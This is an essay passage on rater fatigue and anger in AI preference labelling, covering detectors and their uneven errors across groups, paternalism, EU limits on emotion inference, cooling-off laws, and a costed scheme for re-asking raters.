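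But the simulation made fatigue lower performance by 2 or 4 per cent, so avoiding tired annotators was bound to help. The tasks also had right answers, so the experiment can't show what would happen if tiredness changed a rater's taste. At most, it suggests roughly how much a developer might gain if the assumption were true and he could measure everyone's fatigue.

### What an imperfect detector achieves

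In the earlier example of evenly matched pairs, a fifth of the labels are 15 percentage points more likely to favour the soothing reply, which produces an overall shift of 3 points. Out of 1,000 labels, 200 are affected. Suppose a developer's detector catches 70 per cent of the affected labels and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the unaffected ones.

It therefore flags 140 affected labels and 160 sound ones. If he drops them all, he loses 30 per cent of his data, and more than half of what he loses was sound. Of the 700 labels that remain, 60 are affected, or about 8.6 per cent, and the overall shift falls from 3 points to about 1.3. The standard error rises by about a fifth. Dropping isn't his only option:

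| What he does with flagged labels | Labels used | Remaining shift towards soothing reply |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in full | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| Gives them half weight | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| Drops them | 700 | 1.3 points |
| Subtracts 7 points, the flagged group's average shift | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| Subtracts 15 points, as if every flag were right | 1,000 | −1.5 points |

Correcting the flagged group by its average shift works best and keeps every label. That average is only 7 points because more than half of the flagged labels were sound. Subtracting the full 15 points overcorrects and leaves a shift half as large as the original, now in favour of the blunt reply.

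Whether dropping labels is worthwhile depends on how strongly the later training optimises. With the weak penalty used earlier, a 3-point shift led the trained model to give the soothing reply 77 per cent of the time. A 1.3-point shift would reduce that to about 63 per cent, so even this mediocre detector would make a noticeable difference.

The example assumes that the detector's false alarms are a fair sample of the sound labels. That may not hold for a detector based on speed, because people who read quickly may also like brisk answers, and dropping their labels would underrepresent that preference. Suppose 60 per cent of the 160 wrongly flagged labels favoured the blunt reply, while the sound labels as a whole were evenly split. After the developer drops everything flagged, 53.6 per cent of the remaining labels favour the soothing reply, which is slightly worse than if he had never used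 the detector.

He would also struggle to learn that his detector catches 70 per cent of affected labels, because he can't tell from a single label whether tiredness changed it. But if he takes rested judgments as the standard, he can measure the average shift in the flagged group by giving a random sample of the flagged pairs to rested raters and comparing the two sets of labels. The difference is the figure he needs for the correction, and he can get it without deciding which flags were right.

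## Whose feedback would be discounted, and who decides

Real filters also misjudge some people more often than others. A rule can reduce a particular group's influence without mentioning language, age or education, and the company that writes the rule may benefit.

### Slow writers and fast readers

For *Native Design Bias* (2024), Reusens, Borchert and colleagues had 124 people write English prompts for language models. Non-native speakers averaged 3.27 minutes per item, and native speakers averaged 2.07. A developer who treated slowness as a sign of fatigue, or set a deadline of two and a half minutes, would mostly flag non-native speakers. But their prompts were about as good. The researchers checked the prompts by hand and accepted 83 per cent from people who spoke only English natively, 82 per cent from native Chinese speakers and 80 per cent from native Dutch speakers. The gap in speed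 may be smaller for preference labels, because comparing two replies is a different task from writing a prompt.

A rule against fast answers affects people who work quickly. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images and videos are, excludes any rating that took less than 10 seconds for an image or 30 seconds for a video. The researchers chose those limits by doing the task themselves, which made their own pace the standard for 145 raters.

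Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, measured how often such a rule is wrong, using an online survey of 4,026 people in Germany. In the text above a question about leaving the European Union, they hid an instruction to click on a logo instead of answering. About 79 per cent of people clicked on it when the instruction stood alone, but only 41 per cent did when it came near the end of four paragraphs. Rettig and Blom then applied a rule that flags anyone who spends less than 300 milliseconds per word. It flagged 43 per cent of people, and about a quarter of those had clicked on the logo, so they must have read the instruction.

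The speed rule's mistakes depended on education:

| Education | Whole sample | Left after the speed rule | Flagged, but had read the instruction | Not flagged, but had missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15.5% | 15.2% | 10.6% | 25.3% |
| High | 33.2% | 33.1% | 43.8% | 25.6% |

The rule wrongly removed many highly educated people, who probably read faster, and kept many less educated people who had skipped the text. Anyone who compared only the first two columns would miss this and conclude that the rule treated both groups alike.

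The logo test measured attention more directly, but using it as a filter would also have changed the sample. Younger people, men and people with less education failed it more often. Dropping everyone who failed would have raised the share of women from 48 to 52 per cent.

Speed also depends on what a rater thinks of the answer. Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, asked people to rate AI answers about climate change on eight qualities, such as clarity and accuracy. High ratings took less time than low ones, partly because anyone who gave a 1 or 2 out of 5 had to say what was wrong. But the pattern also held between 3 and 5, where nobody had to explain. A filter that drops fast ratings would therefore drop more praise than criticism.

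If a filter for rushed ratings dropped the same share of praise for every reply, and the same share of criticism, the replies would stay in the same order. But people get through short replies faster, so the filter may drop more of the ratings those replies receive. Suppose a short tax reply gets 80 good ratings out of 100 and a long one gets 78. If the filter drops 20 of the short reply's good ratings and nothing else, the short reply's approval falls to 75 per cent and the long reply ranks higher.

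### Night workers and second jobs

Some people can only rate at night, because they have another job or look after children during the day. Suppose they give 60 per cent of their labels after 10 p.m., while other raters give 10 per cent of theirs. Counting night labels at half weight would cut the first group's influence by 30 per cent and the second group's by 5.

Bing's judges gave their lowest scores before dawn, but those scores weren't necessarily careless. In the German survey, people who answered between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. were more likely to pass the logo test than people who answered in the morning. The night respondents chose when to answer and had only one questionnaire to fill in, so we can learn little from them about the end of a night shift, but their results do show that the hour alone is a poor reason to distrust someone.

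If the developer estimated tiredness from hours on the platform, he would miss hours worked elsewhere. If he used the time of day, he would discount feedback from a rater who slept until the afternoon and is alert at 2 a.m. To judge tiredness more accurately, he would have to know about raters' other jobs and their sleep, and raters have good reason to keep that private.

### Whether the missing raters matter

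Uneven filters don't always change the results. Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the effects of removing "too fast" responses and respondents*, found that removing very fast answers from nine online surveys left the distribution of answers unchanged. They concluded that answering very fast mainly adds some random noise, if it has any effect. This suggests that such a filter does little harm, but it also weakens the case for using one.

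On some questions, different groups give similar answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes 550 raters, mostly in the United States and Britain, who chose the better of two actions in a range of situations. Their choices were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. A developer who lost some raters from one of these groups would have less data but would not lose a distinct point of view. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, traits such as age and education barely predicted which raters contradicted themselves, so a filter based on inconsistency might affect groups more evenly than one based on speed.

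In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three groups of American raters judge the same 25,500 online comments for offensive language. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. Overall, the differences between groups were small and not all in the same direction. The third group was less likely than the African American group to see a threat in a comment, but slightly more likely to see an insult.

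On about 12 per cent of the comments, the average toxicity ratings from the third group and the African American group differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71 per cent mentioned the identities in the study, compared with about half of the comments on which the two averages matched. Each average came from only five raters, so chance probably produced some of the large gaps, but it wouldn't explain why they were more common on comments about identity. A filter that removed many African American raters might change the labels on comments about African Americans even if it barely changed the average label across the dataset.

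Raters' beliefs may affect their ratings more than their identity does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 posts. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. The gap between people with different beliefs was wider, as those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call the anti-Black posts racist and more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. A developer could therefore keep the racial mix of raters constant and still lose people with particular beliefs.

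That is most likely to happen when a filter judges raters by their labels. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common ways of scoring raters' reliability on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified 15 and 19 per cent of raters as spammers. But once the filters removed more than about 5 per cent of raters, the average label generally moved further from what the genuine raters had said. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority. Most spammers were hard to tell apart from other raters, and the few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. An agreement score can easily miss them when that answer is the popular one.

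A developer who looked for tired raters by their unusual choices would miss those too tired to do anything but pick the popular option, and might discount an alert rater who held a minority view.

*NUTMEG* (2025) offers a partial remedy, a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to separate careless labels from consistent disagreement between groups. In simulations, it estimated reliability about equally well for majority and minority raters, although it had far fewer labels from the minority. It can still fail on items that very few minority raters have labelled. It also requires data on each rater's group, so a developer who wants this fairer treatment has to collect more personal information.

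### Whether discounting is paternalism

A company that decides someone was too tired or angry to judge may seem paternalistic. In a widely used definition, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin describes paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them. Stopping an adult from buying cigarettes for the sake of her health is an example.

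Giving a paid rater's label half weight seems to meet at most one of the conditions for paternalism. She may not have consented, but the developer is trying to get better answers for other people, not to benefit her. He also probably doesn't interfere with her liberty, since she sold him a judgment and he has decided how far to rely on it, much as an editor might cut a tired reporter's paragraph. She could still have a complaint about fairness or pay, and on the equal-standing argument she has lost part of her say. If the vendor locked her out after six hours to protect her health, against her wishes, that would be paternalism, and possibly justified.

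A user's instructions to his own assistant are a different case. Suppose the man with the penalty notice swears at his assistant and tells it never to soothe him about money again. The system detects anger and leaves his settings alone, on the assumption that he will want comfort again tomorrow. The company has overridden his choice about how his own assistant talks to him, without asking, because it thinks it knows what is good for him. That meets Dworkin's conditions, and hiding the override makes it worse, because the man believes his instruction took effect.

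The company might reply that it is protecting him from a choice he didn't really make, which philosophers call soft paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a passer-by may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. But that man doesn't know about the danger, and he could die. The user knows what he is asking for, and he can change the setting back in the morning if he regrets it. It would be different if he had earlier switched on an option to ignore instructions he gives in anger, because then he would have consented.

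The same angry message may also be used in training that affects everyone. If the company gives the message less weight there, it is deciding how to treat millions of other people, and the man has no special right to make that decision. So a company could reasonably follow his instruction in full on his own account and still treat it as weak evidence of what others want.

A company might also ignore him because soothing replies keep people subscribed. This fails Dworkin's third condition, since the motive isn't the man's good, but that hardly makes it more acceptable. Seana Shiffrin defines paternalism more broadly, as substituting your judgment for another person's, on matters that are properly theirs to control, because you think yours is better. On her account, a company that overrode the man's instruction because it trusted its own taste more would be paternalistic even if it wasn't thinking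 of his welfare. Discounting the paid rater's feedback still wouldn't be paternalistic, because how a chatbot should speak to strangers isn't hers to control.

### When the complaint is about the company

Angry feedback is often criticism of the product, and the company that made the product decides how much the feedback counts. As OpenAI has said, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

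Suppose a new model gets 700 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, and 200 of the thumbs-down come from angry users. Its approval rate is 70 per cent. If the company counts the angry ratings at half weight, the rate rises to 78 per cent, though the model hasn't improved. Someone who wants to release the model that week has a reason to find the case for discounting persuasive. The people who choose the rule may sincerely believe that angry users are unreliable, but they will probably still look harder for flaws in a rule that makes their model look worse.

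Users also get angry about price rises, refusals and the withdrawal of a model they liked. Some of this anger has little to do with the answer they were rating, so the developer has a fair reason to discount it. But if refusals are the product's main fault, a rule that discounts anger about refusals will hide that fault.

A company has some reason to listen to angry customers, since they leave. That restrains the company most when customers notice the fault. People who enjoy flattery don't leave because of it, and the rule would discount the ratings of the minority who object. Paid raters restrain the company even less, because a vendor can replace them.

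### What EU law allows

European Union law limits what an employer may find out about a rater's feelings. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Improving training data doesn't qualify for either exception. The ban wasn't in the European Commission's original 2021 proposal (Global Workplace Law & Policy, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025).

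The ban does not cover tiredness. The Act's preamble lists anger as an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. The Commission's guidelines repeat the exclusion, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

The guidelines also limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes facial expressions and typing patterns but not the content of a written text. A vendor therefore may not use AI to infer from a rater's typing rhythm that she is angry. It may apparently infer anger from the wording of her comments, and it may use her typing to infer that she is tired. These limits could change, because the European Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

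It could be hard to tell in practice whether a system detects fatigue or emotion, because slow typing full of corrections might come from exhaustion or from distress. Vendors have good reason to call their products fatigue detectors, but a vendor whose product mostly flags upset people is inferring emotions.

The Platform Work Directive is stricter. It covers people in the EU who get work through digital labour platforms, which probably includes many online raters, though perhaps not those employed by ordinary outsourcing firms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This applies whatever the source of the data, so there is no loophole for written comments. Even a questionnaire about raters' mood would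 probably be unlawful if software used the answers to weight their feedback.

The directive doesn't specify whether tiredness is a psychological state. A platform could argue that it is physical, as the AI Act classes it, while a rater could reply that mental exhaustion after six hours of reading is psychological. The directive also bars platforms from collecting personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work, so a platform couldn't check whether a rater had slept or had just finished another job. Recording how long a rater has been labelling on the platform itself looks much safer.

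Neither of these rules protects angry users. The AI Act's ban covers workplaces and schools, and the directive covers platform workers, so a company may use software to detect a customer's anger, subject to ordinary data-protection law. The law is therefore stricter about raters, for whom discounting isn't paternalistic, than about users, for whom it may be. That makes sense if the aim is to protect workers from surveillance by people who control their pay. But a developer can't assume that a rule for discounting feedback is respectful just because it is lawful.

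### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to base weights on working conditions instead of inferred feelings. The vendor already knows the length of the session, the deadline and whether the last batch contained violent material. A rater can point out errors in these records, which she can't do with a score for irritability. But a rule about conditions still affects some groups more than others, such as night workers, and it will miss the rater who arrives exhausted.

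The developer can give a dated copy of the rule to someone outside the team to prove that he fixed it before seeing which replies it favours. He could still choose a rule that he can guess will help, such as one that discounts anger but not delight. An outsider who reads the rule in advance might at least ask why it treats the two differently.

Publishing the rule's effects by group would help outsiders judge it, provided the developer chooses the right figures. The German survey shows that the mix of people left after filtering can look fair even when the filter's errors are spread very unevenly between groups. The developer would need to report how often the filter wrongly flags people in each group, which requires an independent check of who was paying attention. Results for small groups would also be hard to interpret. If a filter removes 10 per cent of raters at random, it will remove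 four people on average from a group of 40, but anything from one to seven would be unremarkable.

Some mistakes are noticed only when a person looks at the case. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the fastest of the seven readers took a median of 108 seconds to read and rate two stories of about 500 words each. The speed rule from the German survey would require about 300 seconds for the reading alone. The researchers kept this reader's ratings because the reader had studied English and read professionally. They also found that leaving the ratings out changed the models' overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points.

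An appeal could give other raters the same chance to explain themselves. Few people would appeal over a single label worth a dollar or so. It would make more sense to let raters challenge how the rule weights their work overall, and to pay them for their time if they're right. The Platform Work Directive gives platform workers a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them, such as those about earnings or access to work. A weight that changes only the training data probably doesn't qualify. Users are worse off, because they can't appeal if they don't know that their thumbs-down counted for half.

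A developer can often help a rater do better instead of discounting her feedback afterwards. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large preference dataset whose makers mainly gave raters extra guidance when quality slipped, though they also removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* tested a lighter measure, a message that appears as soon as people answer implausibly fast and asks them to take their time. The message would still misjudge fast readers, but it would only annoy them briefly, and their feedback would still count in full.

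### If pay depended on seeming rested

Any of these rules would work less well once raters' pay depended on it. If a vendor paid less for labels from people who seemed tired, raters would learn to seem rested. A rater could choose a reply in 20 seconds and leave the page open for another 40. She could take a break just long enough to reset the session clock and spend that time working for a different platform.

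The signals would get worse without any improvement in the labels. Methods that infer preference strength from response time would count her 40 idle seconds as hesitation. Experienced raters would learn these tricks from each other, while newcomers would lose pay until they did. The raters who most need the money would have the strongest reason to hide their exhaustion, so a filter might well miss the most tired people and catch those who can afford to be honest about being tired.

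If the discounting rule were secret, raters would take longer to learn to act rested, but outsiders couldn't scrutinize the rule, and the other safeguards depend on that scrutiny. It is better to pay raters the same whether their labels count fully or at half weight, so that they gain nothing by pretending to be rested and the developer bears the cost of the discount. The vendor also must not use the weights to assign future work, because raters would soon notice and start acting rested again.

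Even with separate pay, a user who wants his complaint to count, or a rater who cares how the model treats people, may adapt their feedback. If angry feedback counts for less, such a user will learn to complain politely, which is much harder for some people than for others, especially in a second language.

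## Waiting and asking again: what cooling-off rules show

A developer decides what a tired or angry judgment is worth whether he counts every label equally or discounts some. He could instead ask the person who made the judgment. Suppose the rater who picked the soothing tax reply in the seventh hour of her shift sees the same two replies the next morning. She can keep her choice or change it, so she still has her full say. The developer doesn't have to assess her state of mind with a fatigue detector or a mood questionnaire.

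Lawmakers have given buyers a similar second chance since the 1960s, and have imposed waits on some graver decisions.

### A right to cancel and a compulsory wait

Some cooling-off rules let a person undo a decision, while others delay when it takes effect. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) lists compulsory waits in various places for guns, abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption, alongside the consumer's right to undo a large purchase.

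In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives people three business days to cancel a sale made at their home, workplace or dormitory, or at a seller's temporary location, such as a hotel room or fairground. The rule doesn't cover sales under $25 at home or under $130 at temporary locations. It applies even if the buyer invited the salesperson. The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw, without giving a reason, from most contracts made online, by phone or away from the trader's premises. For goods, the 14 days start on delivery, so buyers can inspect what they bought.

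| Rule | What brings it into play | Length | If the person does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| US door-to-door sales | Where the sale happens | 3 business days | The sale stands |
| EU distance and doorstep sales | How or where the buyer agrees | 14 days | The sale stands |
| Handguns in some US states | What the person is buying | Usually 2 to 7 days | The buyer never collects the gun |
| Divorce by agreement in China | What the couple is asking for | 30 days | The application lapses |

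Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, give the best-known justification for rules like these. They defend "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and cost everyone else little. Suppose a share p of people would make a mistake and each gains B from the rule, while everyone else loses C, and running the rule costs I per person. Leaving aside companies' profits, the rule is worth having if

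p × B > (1 − p) × C + I

A right to cancel does well on this test because C is close to zero: a printed notice costs a few cents. If 5 per cent of the people who buy a vacuum cleaner at the door would be $100 better off without it, the right would be worth $5 per sale if they all cancelled, but only 10 cents if one in 50 of them did. A compulsory wait doesn't depend on anyone remembering to cancel, but C can be large. A woman who wants a gun because her former partner is threatening her has to wait as long as a man who is furious with his neighbour.

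### How rarely people cancel

Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, reports a 2010 telephone survey of American businesses thought to be subject to cooling-off rules. His assistants called 1,875 businesses, and 200 agreed to answer. Most were home improvement contractors and the rest were gyms. Of the 155 that gave customers a written notice of the right to cancel, 35 per cent said nobody ever cancelled within three days, and another 29 per cent said fewer than one customer in a hundred did.

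Buyers seem more likely to use their right to cancel when sellers tell them about it aloud. Among sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53 per cent said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller didn't mention it because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

These figures are sellers' estimates, and the nine in ten sellers who refused to take part may include the pushier ones, whose customers have more to regret. Few cancellations could also mean that few buyers were unhappy. A 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC found nobody who had used the three-day rule, but few buyers were dissatisfied, and about 82 per cent received their goods after the three days had passed. Sovern told Marketplace (2024) that sellers may also be offering better deals because buyers can back out. He thinks the right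 may do little good, though it costs little.

People who regret a purchase may still not cancel it. Sovern suggests that buyers start to value something once they think of it as theirs, and look for reasons to believe they chose well. They may also buy because they can cancel, and then never get round to it. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* adds that buyers may want to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that cooling-off periods have survived because government advisers found new justifications for them, not because they worked.

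Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes a study at Deakin University in Australia in which people with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. A developer who merely told raters that they could revise old labels would probably hear from almost none of them, so the developer has to ask them whether they still agree with those labels.

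A developer who asks raters to confirm their labels also has to decide what to do with the labels of those who don't reply. Under an American model law proposed in 1970, a doorstep sale would bind the buyer only if she confirmed it in writing to the seller. The same rule for labels would discard the work of every rater who had moved to another job.

### Guns, divorce and abortion

The best evidence that a wait can change what people do comes from gun laws. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) collected every change to American states' waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere, controlling for factors such as income, alcohol consumption and background checks. Waiting periods were associated with about 17 per cent fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a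 year in an average state.

Other things could have changed when states chose to adopt waiting periods, so Luca and colleagues looked separately at 19 states that got one only because of a federal law in force from 1994 to 1998. The estimated fall in gun killings was again 17 per cent. Killings by other means didn't rise significantly, so people don't seem to have switched weapons. The result for suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent in the main analysis, but this didn't hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, and some analyses suggested that people partly switched to other methods.

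This is good evidence that a few days' delay can prevent some killings, but it doesn't show that buyers calmed down and changed their minds. Luca and colleagues note that the opportunity to use the gun may also pass during the wait, or that the wait may deter someone who wants a gun only for a short-lived, violent purpose. They counted deaths and didn't ask buyers what they wanted before and after the wait.

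Divorce figures are harder to interpret. Registered divorces in China fell sharply in 2021, when the 30-day wait began. But a new wait lowers the count at first even if every couple goes ahead, because it pushes some divorces into a later month. Couples who expected the rule also had a reason to divorce before it started. Either spouse can withdraw the application during the 30 days, so a withdrawal may mean that the couple made up or that one spouse blocked the other. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow the couples for years and ask both spouses.

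People can also use a waiting period to obstruct a decision, as critics of compulsory waits before abortion argue. A woman who has already made up her mind may need a second trip to a distant clinic and a second day off work, and the delay can push the abortion later into the pregnancy. In the terms of Camerer and colleagues, the harm to people who don't need the wait (C) is high and falls hardest on those with little money, and the benefit to people who do need it (B) is small if few women were undecided. A company could obstruct feedback in the same way by holding back only angry complaints for confirmation. This would make criticism harder to give than praise, even if the company described the wait as a chance to reflect.

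### Sleeping on an unfair offer

Economists have tested the effect of delay on anger with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. People often reject low offers even though it costs them money, and brain-imaging studies link these rejections to feelings such as anger.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play for ten euros. Half of the responders answered as soon as they saw the offer. The others saw it and then spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire before answering. Without the delay, nobody accepted an offer of one euro and 16 per cent accepted two. After the delay, the figures were 66 and 75 per cent. Each group had only 42 responders and most offers were above two euros, so each percentage is based on a few people.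 But the difference is very large, and Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite other experiments with similar results, including one in which people who had to decide quickly accepted fewer unfair offers.

The closest experiment to relabelling asked the same people twice. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran the game online with 1,250 people. Proposers could offer an even split of ten points or keep eight and give two. The responders answered, learned only then that they could reconsider, and got an email 24 hours later asking for a final decision. Some people played for cash, at one euro a point. For others, each point was a lottery ticket, also worth one euro on average, with a small chance of winning 500. The researchers used the lottery to make the stakes feel high. These are the answers of people who got the unfair offer:

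| Playing for | Accepted twice | Rejected, then accepted | Accepted, then rejected | Rejected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 48 | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| Lottery tickets | 78 | 11 | 3 | 20 |

Rejections fell from 28 to 21 per cent among people playing for lottery tickets, but only from 43 to 39 per cent among those playing for cash. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes seem high. They may be right, but the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak. Among people who changed their answer, 11 of 14 in the lottery group and 9 of 15 in the cash group moved towards accepting, a gap that could easily be chance.

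The table also shows that about one person in seven in each group gave a different answer the next day. In the cash group most of those changes cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the totals would have thought that hardly anybody had reconsidered. The experiment had no group that answered twice without a delay, so nobody knows how many people would have switched anyway.

Oddly, a ten-minute delay had more effect in Maastricht than a whole day had on people playing for cash online, possibly because the Maastricht students hadn't yet given an answer when the delay began. Oechssler and colleagues suspect that people in their experiment were reluctant to change their first answer, and that it therefore understates the effect of cooling off. If so, a pause before the first label might affect raters' choices more than a second look afterwards. Raters could read a pair of responses,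 do something else and then choose, though this would slow down every label.

Neither experiment shows that the later answer is better. The responders' anger was integral, meaning that the offer itself caused it, and the offer was just as unfair after a night's sleep. Someone who then took the two euros had decided that the money mattered more than punishing the other player. Grimm and Mengel ask why people under no time pressure would choose differently at first if the delayed answer reveals their true preference. Delay can weaken justified anger as well as unjustified anger, so a developer who kept only the cooler answer would lose some of both.

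### When courts prefer the heated statement

Courts sometimes trust a statement more because the speaker was upset. American courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they say. Rule 803(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an excited utterance, a statement about a startling event by someone still "under the stress of excitement that it caused". The traditional reasoning is that a shocked person has had no time to invent a story. If a cyclist shouts after a crash that the van went through a red light, a bystander may repeat this in court. If the cyclist says it the next day, after talking to his insurer, the exception no longer applies.

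The exception and the cooling-off rules are more compatible than they seem. A delay would give the cyclist time to shade his report of what he saw, but it gives the woman buying a vacuum cleaner time to work out whether she wants to commit herself to the payments. The exception also requires that the event caused the excitement, so being upset about an earlier quarrel at home wouldn't qualify the cyclist's report.

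An angry message to a chatbot can contain both a report and a decision. The man with the penalty notice is reporting when he writes that the chatbot told him not to worry and he now owes several months of penalties. He then adds that it must never comfort him about money again, which is a decision he might want to revisit. After a night's sleep, he could make a better decision but give a vaguer or more polite report.

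Excitement is a better sign of sincerity than of accuracy, since a shocked witness may have seen very little. Still, the hearsay exception for excited utterances gives developers a good reason to keep a rater's first answer after collecting a second.

### What carries over to labels

None of the rules in the first table requires anyone to judge how a person feels. The FTC's rule, for example, depends on where the sale took place, not on whether the buyer felt pressured. A developer can likewise decide which labels to ask for again based on when they were given or what the prompt was about, or can pick them at random. This avoids most of the trouble with detectors, including the European limits on inferring workers' emotions. Because the same rater judges both times, a rater with unusual taste can confirm her first judgment, whereas a filter based on agreement might have removed her.

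But a right to cancel would be useless for labels, because a rater, unlike a buyer who regrets a $2,000 contract, has no stake in a label worth about a dollar and will soon forget it. Correcting one label among many thousands also does almost nothing for the model, so a second answer is valuable mainly for what it shows about all the similar labels that nobody repeats.

A buyer can also learn more while she waits, by comparing prices or trying the vacuum cleaner if it has arrived. A rater who sees the tax replies again on Tuesday has no information that wasn't available on Monday, so the delay can only lead her to read more carefully or feel differently.

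### A version for training

A developer could repeat a random 5 per cent of all labels, plus every label on a high-stakes prompt, such as one about medication, debt or self-harm. The developer should decide which prompts are high-stakes from the prompts alone, before seeing which replies won. The original rater would then compare the same two replies again on a later working day, early in the shift, with enough time to read them.

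The developer shouldn't show the rater her first answer or tell her which pairs are repeats, because people will defend a choice they never made, as Wu showed by secretly swapping answers. He should also randomise which reply appears on the left. He can tell raters when they start that some pairs will come back. He should pay for repeats at the normal hourly rate and never penalise a changed answer, since a rater who feared a penalty would try to remember what she said before.

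No study has established how long the gap should be. According to Sovern, American lawmakers chose three days largely by feel. At least one American cooling-off period lasts only 30 minutes. A night's sleep and a few dozen other comparisons between the first answer and the repeat seem a sensible minimum. The developer could randomly send some repeats after a day and others after a week, and see whether the results differ.

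Suppose he collects 100,000 labels and pays raters $1.25 for each, the earlier figure for five minutes' work. One per cent of the labels are high-stakes, and about 50 of those will already be in the random sample. Suppose also that one rater in seven changes her answer, as in the online experiment, and that an expert paid $150 an hour spends five minutes on each high-stakes label that changed.

| Item | Labels | Wages |
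|---|---|---|
| First answers | 100,000 | $125,000 |
| Random repeats | 5,000 | $6,250 |
| Other high-stakes repeats | 950 | $1,188 |
| Expert opinions | about 140 | $1,750 |

The extra cost is about $9,200, or 7 per cent. Repeating everything would cost another $125,000, not counting expert review. The definition of high stakes has to be narrow, though, because if it covered 10 per cent of the labels, the extra cost would rise to about $36,000, roughly half of it for experts.

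The random repeats would change about 700 answers, too few to improve 100,000 labels directly. They are mainly useful for measuring whether raters' preferences move in a consistent direction. Suppose 1,000 of them repeat labels from the end of a work shift, all on pairs where one reply is clearly more soothing. The next morning, 150 raters switch from the soothing reply to the blunt one and 100 switch the other way. The net change is 5 percentage points toward the blunt reply, with a standard error of about 1.6.

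People may change their minds whenever they look twice, so the developer needs a comparison before he blames tiredness. The other 4,000 repeats provide one if those raters were rested both times. If their changes cancel out, tiredness or something else about late shifts probably caused the 5-point difference. He could also ask raters to redo a few hundred of their morning labels late in a shift. If tiredness is the cause, their answers should move towards the soothing reply.

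A 5 per cent sample won't be large enough for every question. If only 100 of the late-shift repeats concern debt, the standard error for that topic is about 5 points, and the developer would have to repeat more debt labels to detect a shift of the same size. Raters who share a vendor and a schedule also provide less information than the same number of independent raters.

### When the two answers differ

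The developer should keep both answers, record when each was given, and decide how to use them according to the kind of question. Letting the second answer replace the first, as the final decision did in the online experiment, would be simpler, but it would assume that the second answer is better, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

When the choice between two replies depends on a fact, checking that fact can show which of a rater's answers should count. If she first chose the soothing reply and then noticed that waiting carries a financial penalty, her second answer corrects a mistake and should count. If she noticed the penalty the first time but missed it the second, her first answer should count.

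On a question of tone, the developer can give each of a rater's two answers half weight, so that a repeated pair counts no more than any other. Two matching answers then make one full label, and two different ones make a tie, which fairly records a rater who could go either way. To find out whether the rater has no preference or two steady ones that depend on the time of day, the developer can show the pair again late in another shift. Across many such pairs, raters with an evening preference will tend to repeat their earlier evening choice more often than raters with no preference.

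If a rater changes a high-stakes label when asked again, the label should go to an expert, because a third answer from the same rater would only break the tie. The expert should read the replies before seeing either of the rater's answers. The rater can also explain her choices once both are recorded.

When many raters' answers shift in the same direction, the developer has to decide what to do with the roughly 94,000 labels he didn't repeat. He can subtract the measured shift from late labels of the same kind, or shorten the sessions that produce it. Subtracting the shift makes the morning answers the standard, which is easy to defend if tired raters were missing facts but much harder if they wanted a gentler tone. Because he kept both answers, he can fit one reward model with the correction and one without, and see which replies they rank differently.

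Asking a rater again can't reveal a mistake she makes both times, perhaps because she has only three minutes to answer on each day. High test-retest consistency, meaning that raters usually repeat their answers, shows that the labels are stable, but they may still be wrong.

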